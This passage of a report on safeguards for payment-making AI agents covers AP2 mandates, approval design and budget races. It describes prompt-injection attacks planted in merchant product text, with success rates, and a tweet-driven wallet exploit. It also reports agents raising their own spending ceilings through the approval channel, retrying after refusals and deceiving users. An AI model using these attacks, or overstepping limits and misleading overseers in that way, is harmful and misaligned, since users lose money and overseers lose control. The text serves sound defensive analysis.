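- The **credential provider**, for example a digital wallet, keeps the user's payment methods and releases a payment token for a purchase.
- The **merchant payment processor** handles the payment for the merchant.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The other companies may use one, but they have to run every check on a mandate in ordinary code.

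AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains the reason for this rule on its security page, which assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and concludes that "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers". Supporters of server-side limits make the same assumption.

### A purchase, step by step

Suppose the firm's office manager wants a label printer. Two models would do, at $149 and $189, and she prefers the cheaper one. Both are out of stock, so she asks an agent to buy one when it can. The purchase then goes as follows:

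1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the two printers and the shops she trusts. The Payment Mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to one of those shops.
2. The trusted surface shows her both drafts. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
3. She leaves. Some days later the agent finds a printer at a listed shop, and the shop signs a checkout with the item and the price.
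4. The agent drafts a closed version of each mandate and signs it with its own private key. Each contains a hash of the shop's checkout, so neither works for a different purchase.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and the conditions and then releases a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token to the shop with the open and closed Checkout Mandates. The shop compares the items with the conditions and starts the payment.
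7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the manager stays at her desk, she approves the finished purchase instead, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates directly.

The trusted surface can sign a mandate with the user's own key. It can also use a key belonging to the company that provides the agent, if the shop and the credential provider trust that company. The company then has to make sure that the agent can't reach the key, or the agent could approve its own mandates.

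She also has to read the drafts carefully, because the agent writes them. A manipulated agent could propose a maximum of $2,000, and if she approved it, every later check would use that figure.

### How the constraints work

AP2's word for the conditions in an open mandate is constraints. These are the most relevant:

| Constraint | A purchase passes if | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The shop is on the list | The merchant |
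| Line items | It contains the required number of listed items and nothing else | The merchant |
| Allowed payees | The payee is on the list | The credential provider |
| Amount range | The amount is within the range and in the right currency | The credential provider |
| Budget | The amount plus all earlier payments under the mandate is within the maximum | The credential provider |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within the maximum | The credential provider |
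| Reference | The purchase belongs to the linked Checkout Mandate | The credential provider |

The card network may also check the constraints on payment. The list of allowed payees is an allowlist, the top of the amount range is a per-transfer ceiling, and the budget follows the rule S + a ≤ B, with B set for a single mandate. The credential provider therefore needs a correct running total, just like a provider that enforces ceilings on a key. A mandate still relies on a server to refuse payments, but it gives that server more information to check each payment against.

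The merchant checks the items because, for privacy, the Payment Mandate contains only a hash of the checkout. But a dishonest shop could add a $10 cable to the $149 printer and skip the check, and the credential provider would see only a $159 payment to a listed shop. The manager could later use the mandates and receipts to prove that she never authorised a cable, but AP2 leaves others to decide how to resolve such a dispute.

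A firm can also get the units wrong. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, but its example maximum is 100.50 and its example budget is 1000.00. If a firm enters 100000 for a $1,000 budget because it expects cents, and the credential provider reads the figure as dollars, the budget becomes $100,000.

Another weak point is that a mandate could be reused. The manager wants one printer, so her mandate should pay for only one. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Credential providers, networks and processors are allowed to refuse overlapping purchases but don't have to. The strict duty therefore falls on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it, which would help as long as the model can't reach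 the key. A firm would be safer with a credential provider that always refuses the second purchase.

Finally, constraints work only if someone fills them in. AP2 refuses a purchase if the mandate contains a constraint that the checking software doesn't recognise, but if the list of constraints is empty, every purchase passes. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that the tests supplied with AP2's software confirm this.

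They also found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents creates its mandates without any constraints. The other, for unattended purchases, sets a list of payees and an amount range. The first is for purchases that the user approves on the spot, so whoever wrote it may have thought constraints unnecessary. But developers often start from sample code, and one who adapts this sample may not notice that the constraints are missing. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access unless a rule permits it, an empty list would instead authorise nothing by default.

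### Attacks before the signature

A valid signature proves that a mandate has not changed since it was signed. But before the signing, the agent reads descriptions that merchants wrote and chooses a product.

The first published demonstration came in January 2026. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first. The agent ranked it first in all ten trials with the instruction and in none of the ten without it. In six of the ten attacks, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for.

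In a separate test, a malicious user asked the agent for other customers' data, and it disclosed some in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The ranking test is more convincing, but it measured which product ranked first, not which one the agent bought. Debi and colleagues didn't test a defence.

In September 2026, Louck and colleagues ran a much larger study on Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2. They assumed an honest user and put the malicious text in the merchant's product descriptions. All the users and cards were invented. The text attacked the purchase in three ways:

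| What the merchant's text did | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another user's payment methods | 50 | 90% |
| Told the agent to alter the purchase, for example by adding an item or raising a price | 50 | 56% |
| Made a false claim, for example that the cheaper product had been discontinued | 90 | 73.3% |

The instructions to look up another user or alter the purchase went to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample's default model. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, accepted the false claim 73.3% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the older model.

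These rates apply to a persistent attacker. The researchers rewrote the two kinds of instruction over three rounds, and the success rate rose from 32% to 90% for the lookup and from 14% to 56% for the altered purchase. A merchant could do the same, since it can edit its descriptions as often as it likes. The lookup gave the agent a label, such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which nobody can use to make a payment, so the harm was smaller than the phrase "payment credentials" may suggest.

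### Why a false claim is harder to resist than an instruction

The tests in the previous section mostly measured whether a model obeys an attacker's instruction. A claim like "The $149 printer has been discontinued, and the $189 model replaces it" contains no instruction. If the claim were true, an honest assistant would recommend the $189 printer, so training a model to ignore commands in product descriptions doesn't help much.

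Louck and colleagues tried such claims on 17 Google models, and the claims succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models were no safer, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 61.9%. The claim succeeded 41.1% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only 1.2% with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 checked with the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

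That is strong evidence for choosing the model carefully. An office manager who used Opus 5 would have avoided nearly all of these false recommendations. But the designers of a payment protocol can't rely on careful choices, because they don't control which models other companies use. Price wouldn't have led a buyer to a safe model either. In a separate test of the lookup attack, two equally priced models leaked data in 95% and 85% of trials, while one of Google's free open-weight models did so in only 5%.

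The researchers also tried the false claims on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the strongest version into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. It never did so when the page lacked the sentence. Google's filter apparently checked what the user typed more strictly than what the assistant read elsewhere, which always includes merchants' text.

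In all these tests, success meant that the agent recommended the more expensive product. The user could still have declined to buy it, but would have seen a genuine product at its advertised price, with nothing to suggest that the cheaper one was still available.

### What constraints would have stopped

Louck and colleagues also checked how far constraints help when someone does fill them in. They took successful attacks on 27 models and ran the results through AP2's own checks for payees and amounts:

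| Result of the attack | Cases | What the checks did |
|---|---|---|
| The payment went to the attacker's account | 634 | The list of payees refused all of them |
| The price rose from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum at the requested price refused all of them |
| The purchase included an extra item at the same total | 597 | The maximum accepted all of them |
| The agent chose a dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum refused all of them, but a generous one would not |

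An allowlist and an amount ceiling therefore provided most of the protection, and a scoped key can have both without any mandate. A record of the order should do better only against the extra items. AP2's line items constraint would block a purchase containing an unlisted item, but the merchant checks that constraint, and in this attack the merchant is the attacker.

### A defence, and the case it can only flag

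The researchers then built a defence called A-VIP, which mainly checks the agent's requests and the signed purchase, regardless of what the merchant wrote. It also includes a filter for suspicious text, but they don't rely on it. The filter wrongly flagged 12% of harmless texts in one test, and attackers who could see its verdicts got 79% of their instructions to alter a purchase past it by rewriting them.

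A-VIP protects payment methods by stopping the agent from naming a user. In AP2's sample, the agent requests payment methods from the wallet by email address, and the wallet returns them for any address. With A-VIP, the agent sends only its session number, and the server looks up who is logged in and returns a single-use token for one purchase from one merchant. The researchers concede that an ordinary access check on the wallet's server would also have stopped the leak. The 90% figure reflects a missing server-side rule more than a flaw in mandates, and no mandate could have prevented the leak, because the lookup happens before one exists. Google accepted the leak as a bug of moderate severity but had not finished fixing it when the researchers wrote.

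To protect the purchase, A-VIP records every product and price when the agent first displays them. It later accepts the signed purchase only if:

- every item was on display at the same price;
- the quantity is no more than the user requested;
- the total equals the sum of the lines;
- the payee is the merchant that displayed the product.

These comparisons caught every kind of altered purchase in the researchers' tests and raised no false alarms. They take well under a millisecond. They would also catch the $10 cable, unless the shop had displayed it.

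None of these checks catches the false claim about stock. Louck and colleagues ran 68 purchases that resulted from such claims through the comparisons, which correctly flagged none of them because each was for a real product at its real price. To refuse the $189 printer, a server would need information showing that the $149 one was still available. The merchant may be the only source for it, and some out-of-stock claims are true.

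A-VIP therefore requires the user to confirm a purchase when the request has no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that fits it. This rule flagged all 68 purchases. In 24 requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it also required confirmation for all 16 without a budget, but for none of the 8 with one. Users may also confirm without thinking.

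The researchers say that a stated budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. That seems true only if the budget is below the price of the more expensive product. The office manager set a maximum of $200, which covers both printers, so A-VIP would not ask her anything, and a false claim that the cheaper one was discontinued would cost her $40. With a maximum of $150, the credential provider would refuse the $189 printer, but if the cheaper one had been discontinued, she would get no printer. None of AP2's standard constraints can express "the cheaper one if it's available", and even if one could, somebody would still have to check whether the cheaper printer was available.

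### Problems beyond product descriptions

Aviv and colleagues examined all of version 0.2 in August 2026. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. They listed 48 threats, rated eight high in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated all eight in five attacks. They conclude that a purchase with valid signatures may still not reflect what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information behind it.

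One of the eight is false information that reaches the agent before anyone signs. Its score is the average of 8.3 for technical severity and 6.5 for how much the agent's autonomy makes things worse, multiplied by 0.97 because the attack has been shown only in demonstrations:

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

A high rating starts at 7.0. The 6.5 is the sum of ten judgements, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and lowering just one of them by half a point would bring the score down to 6.9. The scores also assume that a deployment has no protections. So the count of eight depends a good deal on judgement, and the list of threats is probably more useful to a developer than the ranking.

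The analysis is most helpful in showing how risk depends on the way companies connect their systems. In some deployments, the shopping agent and the merchant's agent get product data from the same tool server, so an attacker who controls that server can mislead both. If the server gives both agents a false price, the displayed price will match the price in the signed checkout, and A-VIP's comparisons would presumably find nothing wrong.

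Marketplaces cause a different problem. The user may sign a mandate that names the marketplace, while a seller the user never sees supplies the goods and sets the price. Naming the marketplace as the allowed payee is then about as broad as a card rule that permits any hotel.

### What a mandate adds to a ceiling

The invoice agent couldn't use AP2 yet because it pays by bank transfer. AP2 started with cards and has a sample for x402, and support for real-time bank transfers is planned. But the firm could have its own server compare each payment with a signed order. The table shows what this check would add to a key with a $200 ceiling and an allowlist of suppliers.

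| Payment | Ceiling and allowlist | With a mandate for each order |
|---|---|---|
| $75 to a fraudster's account | Refused | Refused |
| $90 to the paper merchant for paper nobody ordered | Accepted | Refused, as no mandate exists |
| A second $75 payment for the same order | Accepted | Refused, if the server has marked the mandate as used |
| $189 for a printer when the $149 one was available | Accepted | Accepted, if the mandate permits both |
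| $75 for paper that never arrives | Accepted | Accepted |

Mandates help most with payments to legitimate suppliers, where an allowlist is no use. They also reduce what a dishonest supplier could gain by manipulating the agent. With ceilings alone, the agent could pay such a supplier up to $1,000 in a day, whereas mandates would limit it to what the firm had agreed to spend on that supplier's open orders, which might be $80.

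The main drawback of mandates is the work of creating them. The invoice agent pays 264 invoices a month, and someone has to authorise each order. If the agent drafts the mandates and a busy employee approves them unread, they add little protection. Recurring orders take less work. For a monthly paper delivery, one mandate could allow twelve payments of at most $80 each, with a budget of $960 for the year.

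A firm that uses mandates still needs a limit on total spending. Each AP2 budget covers a single mandate, and none of the standard constraints limits the combined total across mandates. Twenty open orders of up to $200 each would authorise up to $4,000 in total, and an agent could spend it all in one day unless the provider also enforced the firm's $1,000 limit.

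## The case for human approval, and who may change a limit

A mandate records what the firm wanted on the day somebody signed it. By the time the paper merchant's invoice arrives, the office manager may be refusing to pay until the merchant replaces half the boxes, which were soaked on delivery. The payment provider's server has no record of this dispute. If the invoice gives a new account number, she can also check it by phoning the merchant on the number in last year's contract.

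Her firm also bears the loss. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A firm that pays $100 a month for its model could usually recover at most $1,200 from the developer, however much the agent lost. Supporters of approval conclude that someone who knows what a payment is for, and is responsible for the money, should see it before it goes out. Approval matters most for stablecoin payments, because blockchain transfers are irreversible.

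### Forms of approval

The strictest form of human approval covers every payment. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes it for Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. The agent asks to spend a stated amount at a stated seller, the customer approves the request, and Link issues a single-use payment credential. According to Stripe, customers must also approve each purchase by Muse, Meta's personal agent.

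In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Stripe announced plans to let customers set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval. Link's website offers customers the choice of approving each purchase or a budget.

A firm can also reserve human approval for riskier requests. Fireblocks lets customers require a person's approval above a chosen amount, and the approver gets the request in a mobile app. A new payee is another common trigger, and Fireblocks' *Define Approval Quorums* says a set number of administrators must approve each new address. An agent that has reached its daily ceiling could ask a person for more budget. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage computer systems, in which a problem goes to a person after repeated refusals. This would suit the invoice agent, since three refused payments in a row probably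 mean something is wrong.

An approval should cover only the payment the person saw. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to a hash of the exact request and gives the approval an expiry time. If the office manager approves $170 for the paper merchant, the agent can't use her approval to send $170 to someone else.

### Delay and lost autonomy

An agent that works at night has to wait until morning for approval, and an invoice due at midnight goes unpaid. Approval also takes staff time that the agent was supposed to save.

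For very small payments, human review can cost as much as the purchase. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that people took a median of 33 seconds to decide on a request when the prompt showed its consequences. At $30 an hour, that time costs 28 cents, and the average x402 payment is about 30 cents.

Reviewing the invoice agent's 264 monthly payments at that speed would take about 2.4 hours. A firm could reasonably spend that much time, but by the end of the month the reviewer may no longer be reading the requests.

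### How carefully people review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the largest measurement, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the same agent asked them to approve.

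In another Anthropic test, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode, the classifier that can replace these prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

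Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making Auto Mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas the case for approval assumes a reviewer who is responsible for the money. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent evidence that Auto Mode resists prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

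*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller study that included payments. In a simulation, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. About a third approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Some may have thought the insurance was a good idea, and none were spending real money.

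Asking less often didn't make people more careful in this study. Another 35 participants first set standing rules, and 31 of them chose "ask" for anything that spent money. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet 61% of those asked about the insurance approved it, and the same share approved the lounge pass. Perhaps they felt that their rules already protected them. The sessions lasted only about eleven minutes, so they provide little evidence about fatigue over a month.

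The content of the prompt seems to make a large difference. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and showed each person one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
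| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging that information could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. An accounts clerk who sees one forged invoice a year may be less suspicious than these volunteers.

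The invoice agent's approver should therefore see the purchase order, the supplier's recent invoices and any change of account number. The agent shouldn't write this summary, because a manipulated agent could make a forged invoice look routine. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 people tested with compromised agents noticed the deception. Hossain and colleagues have a separate program record the agent's actions, rather than relying on the agent's own account.

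People who tire of prompts may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the problem was automatic approval. People who leave the prompts on may still approve requests out of fatigue or a need to keep working, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out about software practitioners. A firm therefore shouldn't raise its approval threshold just because its staff have approved every request so far.

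One practitioner in that study refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. So if the office manager rejects a $170 invoice, the server should block further payments for that invoice. Otherwise, the agent could try again with two payments of $85.

### The invoice agent with a $150 threshold

Suppose the firm requires approval for payments above $150 and keeps its other limits. If invoice amounts are roughly normally distributed with the $40 standard deviation assumed earlier, about eight of the month's 264 invoices exceed $150. Reviewing them at 33 seconds each takes less than five minutes.

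| Request | What happens |
|---|---|
| $75 to the paper merchant for paper that arrived | Paid without review |
| $180 to a listed supplier | Waits for a person |
| $170 to the paper merchant for paper nobody ordered | Waits for a person, who can look for the order |
| $90 to the paper merchant for paper nobody ordered | Paid without review |
| $750, misread from a $75 invoice | Refused, because it exceeds the $200 ceiling |
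| $75 to an account that isn't on the list | Refused, unless a person first approves the new payee |
| A payment that would bring the day's total to $1,060 | Refused, unless a person first approves $60 more budget |

The eight larger invoices come to about $1,300, or 7% of the month's $19,800. The other 93% goes out without anyone looking at it. A dishonest supplier who knows the threshold can keep each bill below it.

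The threshold doesn't reduce the most a thief could take in a day, either. Six payments of $150 and one of $100 reach the $1,000 ceiling without needing approval. Lowering the threshold to $100 would send about 70 invoices a month to a person for approval, and the thief could still reach the ceiling with ten payments of $100.

Random checks would make it harder for a supplier to avoid review. If the server also sends one in twenty of the smaller payments to a person, the reviewer gets about 13 more requests a month. If a supplier sends one false $90 bill each month, there is then a 46% chance that at least one reaches a reviewer within a year, though the reviewer still has to notice that it is false.

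Requests for more budget would add about five reviews a month, one for each day the agent reaches its daily ceiling. It would be safer for the provider to offer an increase that expires at midnight than to let a tired approver raise the ceiling permanently.

### Keeping spending separate from administration

The third condition fails if the agent can raise its own ceiling. The simplest protection is to use separate credentials. The invoice agent's key can create transfers, but only an administrator's credential, which the agent never receives, can edit ceilings, payees and keys.

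A loss in May 2026 shows why changes to permissions need a separate check. An attacker manipulated Grok, xAI's language model, into instructing Bankrbot, a payment bot, to send tokens worth roughly $150,000, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Before the attacker requested the payment, a membership token in Grok's wallet had given the wallet wider transfer permissions. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the membership token to the wallet, while CryptoSlate reports in *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* that the attacker found it there. Neither account mentions anyone reviewing the wider permissions. The company behind the bot says about 80% of the funds came back.

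CryptoSlate recommends a separate review whenever a wallet gains new capabilities. In this case, a payment limit might also have reduced the loss, but a limit is little help if the attacker can remove it first. The bot's developers had dropped an earlier safeguard when they rewrote their software, so customers should test their limits again after a provider's update, even if nobody meant to change them.

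### Two people for each change

Fireblocks advises customers to require two approvers for any change to a policy, so that an agent's spending authority "cannot be widened silently". Its administrators must also approve new users. Otherwise, a dishonest administrator could create a second account and use it to approve his own change. Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance* describes a similar protection, which stops people from approving their own requests. Once a customer locks a policy, even the organisation's owner can't change it alone.

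Fireblocks lets a program act as an administrator and approve changes automatically, so requiring two approvals doesn't guarantee that two people have agreed. If a firm has one such program, a change that requires one approval can go through without any human agreeing, and one that requires two needs only one person. The firm would need to require three approvals to be sure that two people had agreed.

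The second person may be as careless as the first. Hossain and colleagues' participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when given a short description. If two approvers each did the same and their mistakes were independent, about 30% of unsafe requests would get both approvals. The true figure is probably higher, because the same misleading prompt could fool both people.

Reducing an agent's permissions should be easier than widening them. Wang requires human authorisation, which can include a fingerprint or face scan, only for changes that broaden what an agent may do. One administrator should be able to revoke a key immediately, without waiting for a second who may be asleep while a thief is using it. The owner of a one-person business has no second approver, but could delay each increase by 24 hours to leave time to cancel it.

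### Confirmation codes and the approval channel

Circle confirms each new limit or address rule with a one-time code emailed to the wallet's owner. To change an existing limit, the owner first has to reset it. Circle's default applies until the new limit is set, so an agent restricted to 20 USDC a month could briefly spend up to 100 USDC. Changing an address list also requires a reset, and the owner then has to add back every rule they want to keep. It seems safer to stop the agent until the new rules are in place.

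A confirmation step protects the firm only if approval comes through a channel the agent can't use. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes raised their own spending ceiling when they could reach the approval channel.

For the invoice agent, the approver should have a separate phone or computer and an account that the agent never uses. An approval app on a phone works as long as the agent has no access to the phone. The firm should check this again whenever it gives the agent a new tool, because the tool might give the agent access to the approval channel.

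### A log of changes

The provider should also log who requested each change, who approved it, and the old and new limits. The agent must not be able to edit this log. In the insurance design by Hua and colleagues, the software sends the user a signed fingerprint of the agent's records after every new entry, so the user can detect later alterations. The same method would work for this log.

A log doesn't prevent a bad change, and it helps only if somebody reads it. The provider could report every increase to someone who had no part in approving it. If someone raised the invoice agent's daily limit from $1,000 to $10,000, the firm could then find out within minutes instead of at the end of the month.

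## Whether every payment is checked against a correct total

If two people must approve every change to the invoice agent's limits, the agent can't raise them itself. The firm could still lose more than $1,000 in a day if the server checks payments against a wrong total, or if some payments never reach that check.

### Requests that read the same total

Two copies of the invoice agent are running at once. The day's total stands at $900, and each copy asks to pay a $90 invoice at the same moment. A careless server could handle the two requests, A and B, like this:

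1. It reads the total for A and gets $900.
2. It reads the total for B before recording anything, and also gets $900.
3. It finds that $900 + $90 is below $1,000 and accepts A.
4. It makes the same comparison for B and accepts B.
5. It adds both payments, and the total becomes $1,080.

Each comparison was correct when the server made it. But the earlier proof that the total never exceeds the ceiling depends on the server finishing one request before it starts the next, which it didn't do here. *Agent libOS* distinguishes a reservation from a preflight check, which rejects a request that cannot fit but sets nothing aside, so any number of preflight checks can pass against the same remaining $100.

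The problem is worse if each agent keeps its own count. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of 10. Each may validly spend 6, but together they spend 12. More checking between the agents wouldn't help, because neither has the total.

The usual fix is a single ledger that checks each payment against the total and reserves the amount in one indivisible step. Requests then have to wait for each other, which hardly matters for twelve invoices a day but could slow an agent that makes thousands of tiny x402 payments.

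The firm could instead split the budget, giving each copy of the agent $500. Neither copy then has to wait for the other, and both can keep paying if the connection between their servers breaks. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that a shared budget can't safely allow this unless someone has divided it beforehand. But a fixed split can leave one copy short while the other has money left over. If one copy has $560 of invoices and the other has $340, the day's total is an ordinary $900, yet the server refuses at least one of the first copy's invoices while $160 of the other's budget goes unused.

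### Totals that lag behind

A total can be out of date even without a race between two requests. Stripe adds up card spending on a "best-effort basis", and a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to count toward a limit.

Suppose the invoice agent paid by card under the same ceilings, and a thief with the card number made one $200 purchase every second. If none of the purchases were added to the day's total for 30 seconds, the server would accept all thirty, and the thief would spend $6,000 despite a daily ceiling of $1,000. Nobody has reported such a loss. The delay may usually be much shorter, and a fraud filter might stop the purchases.

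The per-transfer ceiling still applies to each purchase, so if the server approves n purchases using an outdated total, the loss is at most n × $200. With only the daily ceiling, each purchase could be as large as $1,000, so thirty could total $30,000.

Keeping a small balance behind the card gives some protection when the spending total is late. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe also checks that this balance has enough money, and it holds the amount of each purchase it approves. If the firm kept $1,000 there, the thirty purchases should stop after five, as long as the balance doesn't lag too. Someone would have to top up the balance, though, and any other cards that draw on it would stop working when it ran out.

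The firm could also keep its own total on the server that Stripe contacts before approving a purchase. If that server doesn't respond in time, declining the purchase is the safe choice, but then an outage at the firm stops all its agents' card purchases.

In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a seller of AI output on a live x402 service permission to collect up to one cent, then sent it 50 requests at once. The seller checked each request against the same unspent allowance and served all 50, which should have cost about 4.7 cents. Only four payments settled, for a total of about a tenth of a cent. The researchers attribute the 46 failed payments to the allowance running out, although the four that settled had used only about a tenth of it.

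The buyer's ceiling held here because the blockchain checked each payment again when the seller tried to collect, and the seller bore the loss. Sellers can avoid this loss by delivering only after a payment has settled or the money is locked, but buyers then have to wait, and the approach is awkward when nobody knows the price until the work is done.

### Khan's study

Agents have repeatedly overrun their budgets for model usage. For *Token Budgets*, Sajjad Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for words such as "budget" and "runaway". He confirmed 63 overruns from 2023 to 2026, including one that cost a user about $2,150. He chose projects partly because people had complained about spending, so the count is weak evidence of how common overruns are.

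Khan also reproduced a fault that appears when an agent gives work to several helpers at once. Three helpers shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each helper checked the shared counter, called a language model, and recorded the cost of 23 units afterwards. While they waited for the model, the counter still read zero, so all three went ahead and spent 69 units. He compared this with three more disciplined versions, one of which he ran with two budgets:

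| Version | Budget | Helpers that ran | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| The same design in Rust, with a shorter prompt | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split between the helpers, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split between the helpers, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

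Khan set the model to vary as little as possible, so the 30 runs of each version were nearly identical. The result therefore shows how the fault works but not how often a firm would encounter it. The unlocked counter exceeded the budget only when three calls together cost more than that budget. With 100 units it would have looked safe, so a developer who tests with a generous budget could easily miss the fault.

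The table also shows that reserving units for each call can block calls that the full budget would cover. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units, but the locked version allowed only one because it reserved 31 units for each. The split version gave each helper 20 units, which was less than the reservation, so none of them could start.

Khan studied spending on model usage, and only some of the findings apply to transfers. The same race can occur with transfers, because it needs only a gap between reading the total and updating it, and waiting for a bank creates that gap just as waiting for a model does. The size of the overspend doesn't carry over, since it depended on the budget and the number of helpers. Most of the drawbacks of reserving money also disappear, because a $75 invoice needs a reservation of exactly $75. The Rust compiler rejects code in which two helpers use the same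 budget, but this protects only one program, so a payment provider that serves many programs still needs a lock in its own database.

### Payments still under way

A similar overspend happens when the server releases a reservation too early. In Zhu and Wang's example, two workers are each allowed one payment. The first worker pays. The second sends its request, but the reply gets lost, so the controller treats the payment as failed and gives the second worker's share to the first, which spends it. Then the second worker's payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two.

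As with lost replies, the fix is to keep the amount reserved, which leaves that part of the budget frozen. Zhu and Wang also let a firm write off an unresolved amount permanently, but not make it available again just because time has passed.

Pausing an agent or revoking its key doesn't recall a payment either. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel firm whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The firm pauses the agent, but the payment may still be waiting at the provider and could complete minutes later.

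In one research design, a service records each payment before allowing it to proceed. To close a period, it stops accepting new payments and waits for a final outcome for each one on record. A proof checked by software shows that no further payment can then happen under the earlier permissions. But if an outcome never arrives, the firm can't close its books. The proof assumes that every payment goes through the service and that the provider reports outcomes truthfully. The experiments used a simulated provider.

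In those experiments, one process asked the provider about a payment and paused. Another process recorded the final outcome, and then the first recorded its older answer. This caused six false conflicts that kept the service from closing the period. The researchers fixed this by locking the record during each query to the provider, so a slow reply now delays every other update.

### Between authorisation and settlement

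A total that was correct when the server approved a purchase may be too low once the merchant collects the money. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* states that a ledger can bound spending only if the provider keeps all charges under a payment instruction, including fees and retries, within that instruction's limit and rejects any charge without an instruction.

Card payments don't reliably meet either requirement. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that spending controls don't apply to captures, the step in which a merchant collects the money. A capture of an approved purchase always succeeds, even if the firm has since deactivated the card. Most captures come within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days.

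**Larger captures.** The merchant may also collect more than the server approved. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* lists how much more the card networks' rules allow, and warns that spending can exceed a limit as a result. For a purchase that passed a $200 ceiling, the rules work out as follows:

| Merchant | Permitted excess | Most that a $200 approval can become |
|---|---|---|
| Most online purchases by the cardholder | 15% | $230 |
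| Hotels and cruise lines | 15% | $230 |
| Restaurants and taxis | 20% | $240 |
| Car rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater | $275 |

The excess also depends on the merchant's payment processor, which the buyer doesn't choose. *HoldSpec* (Sharma, 2026) compared the documentation of Stripe and its competitor Adyen, but didn't test either service. Stripe lets some merchants capture 15% more than the approved amount, and up to 30% in certain categories, whereas Adyen allows no excess.

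The server could keep settled spending within $1,000 by reserving 15% more than each approved amount and releasing the difference after capture. If the invoice agent paid by card, an ordinary day's $900 in invoices would need $1,035 in reservations, and the server would refuse the last invoice unless some of the earlier ones had settled. The firm could raise the ceiling or pay by bank transfer where the supplier accepts it, since a transfer settles for the stated amount.

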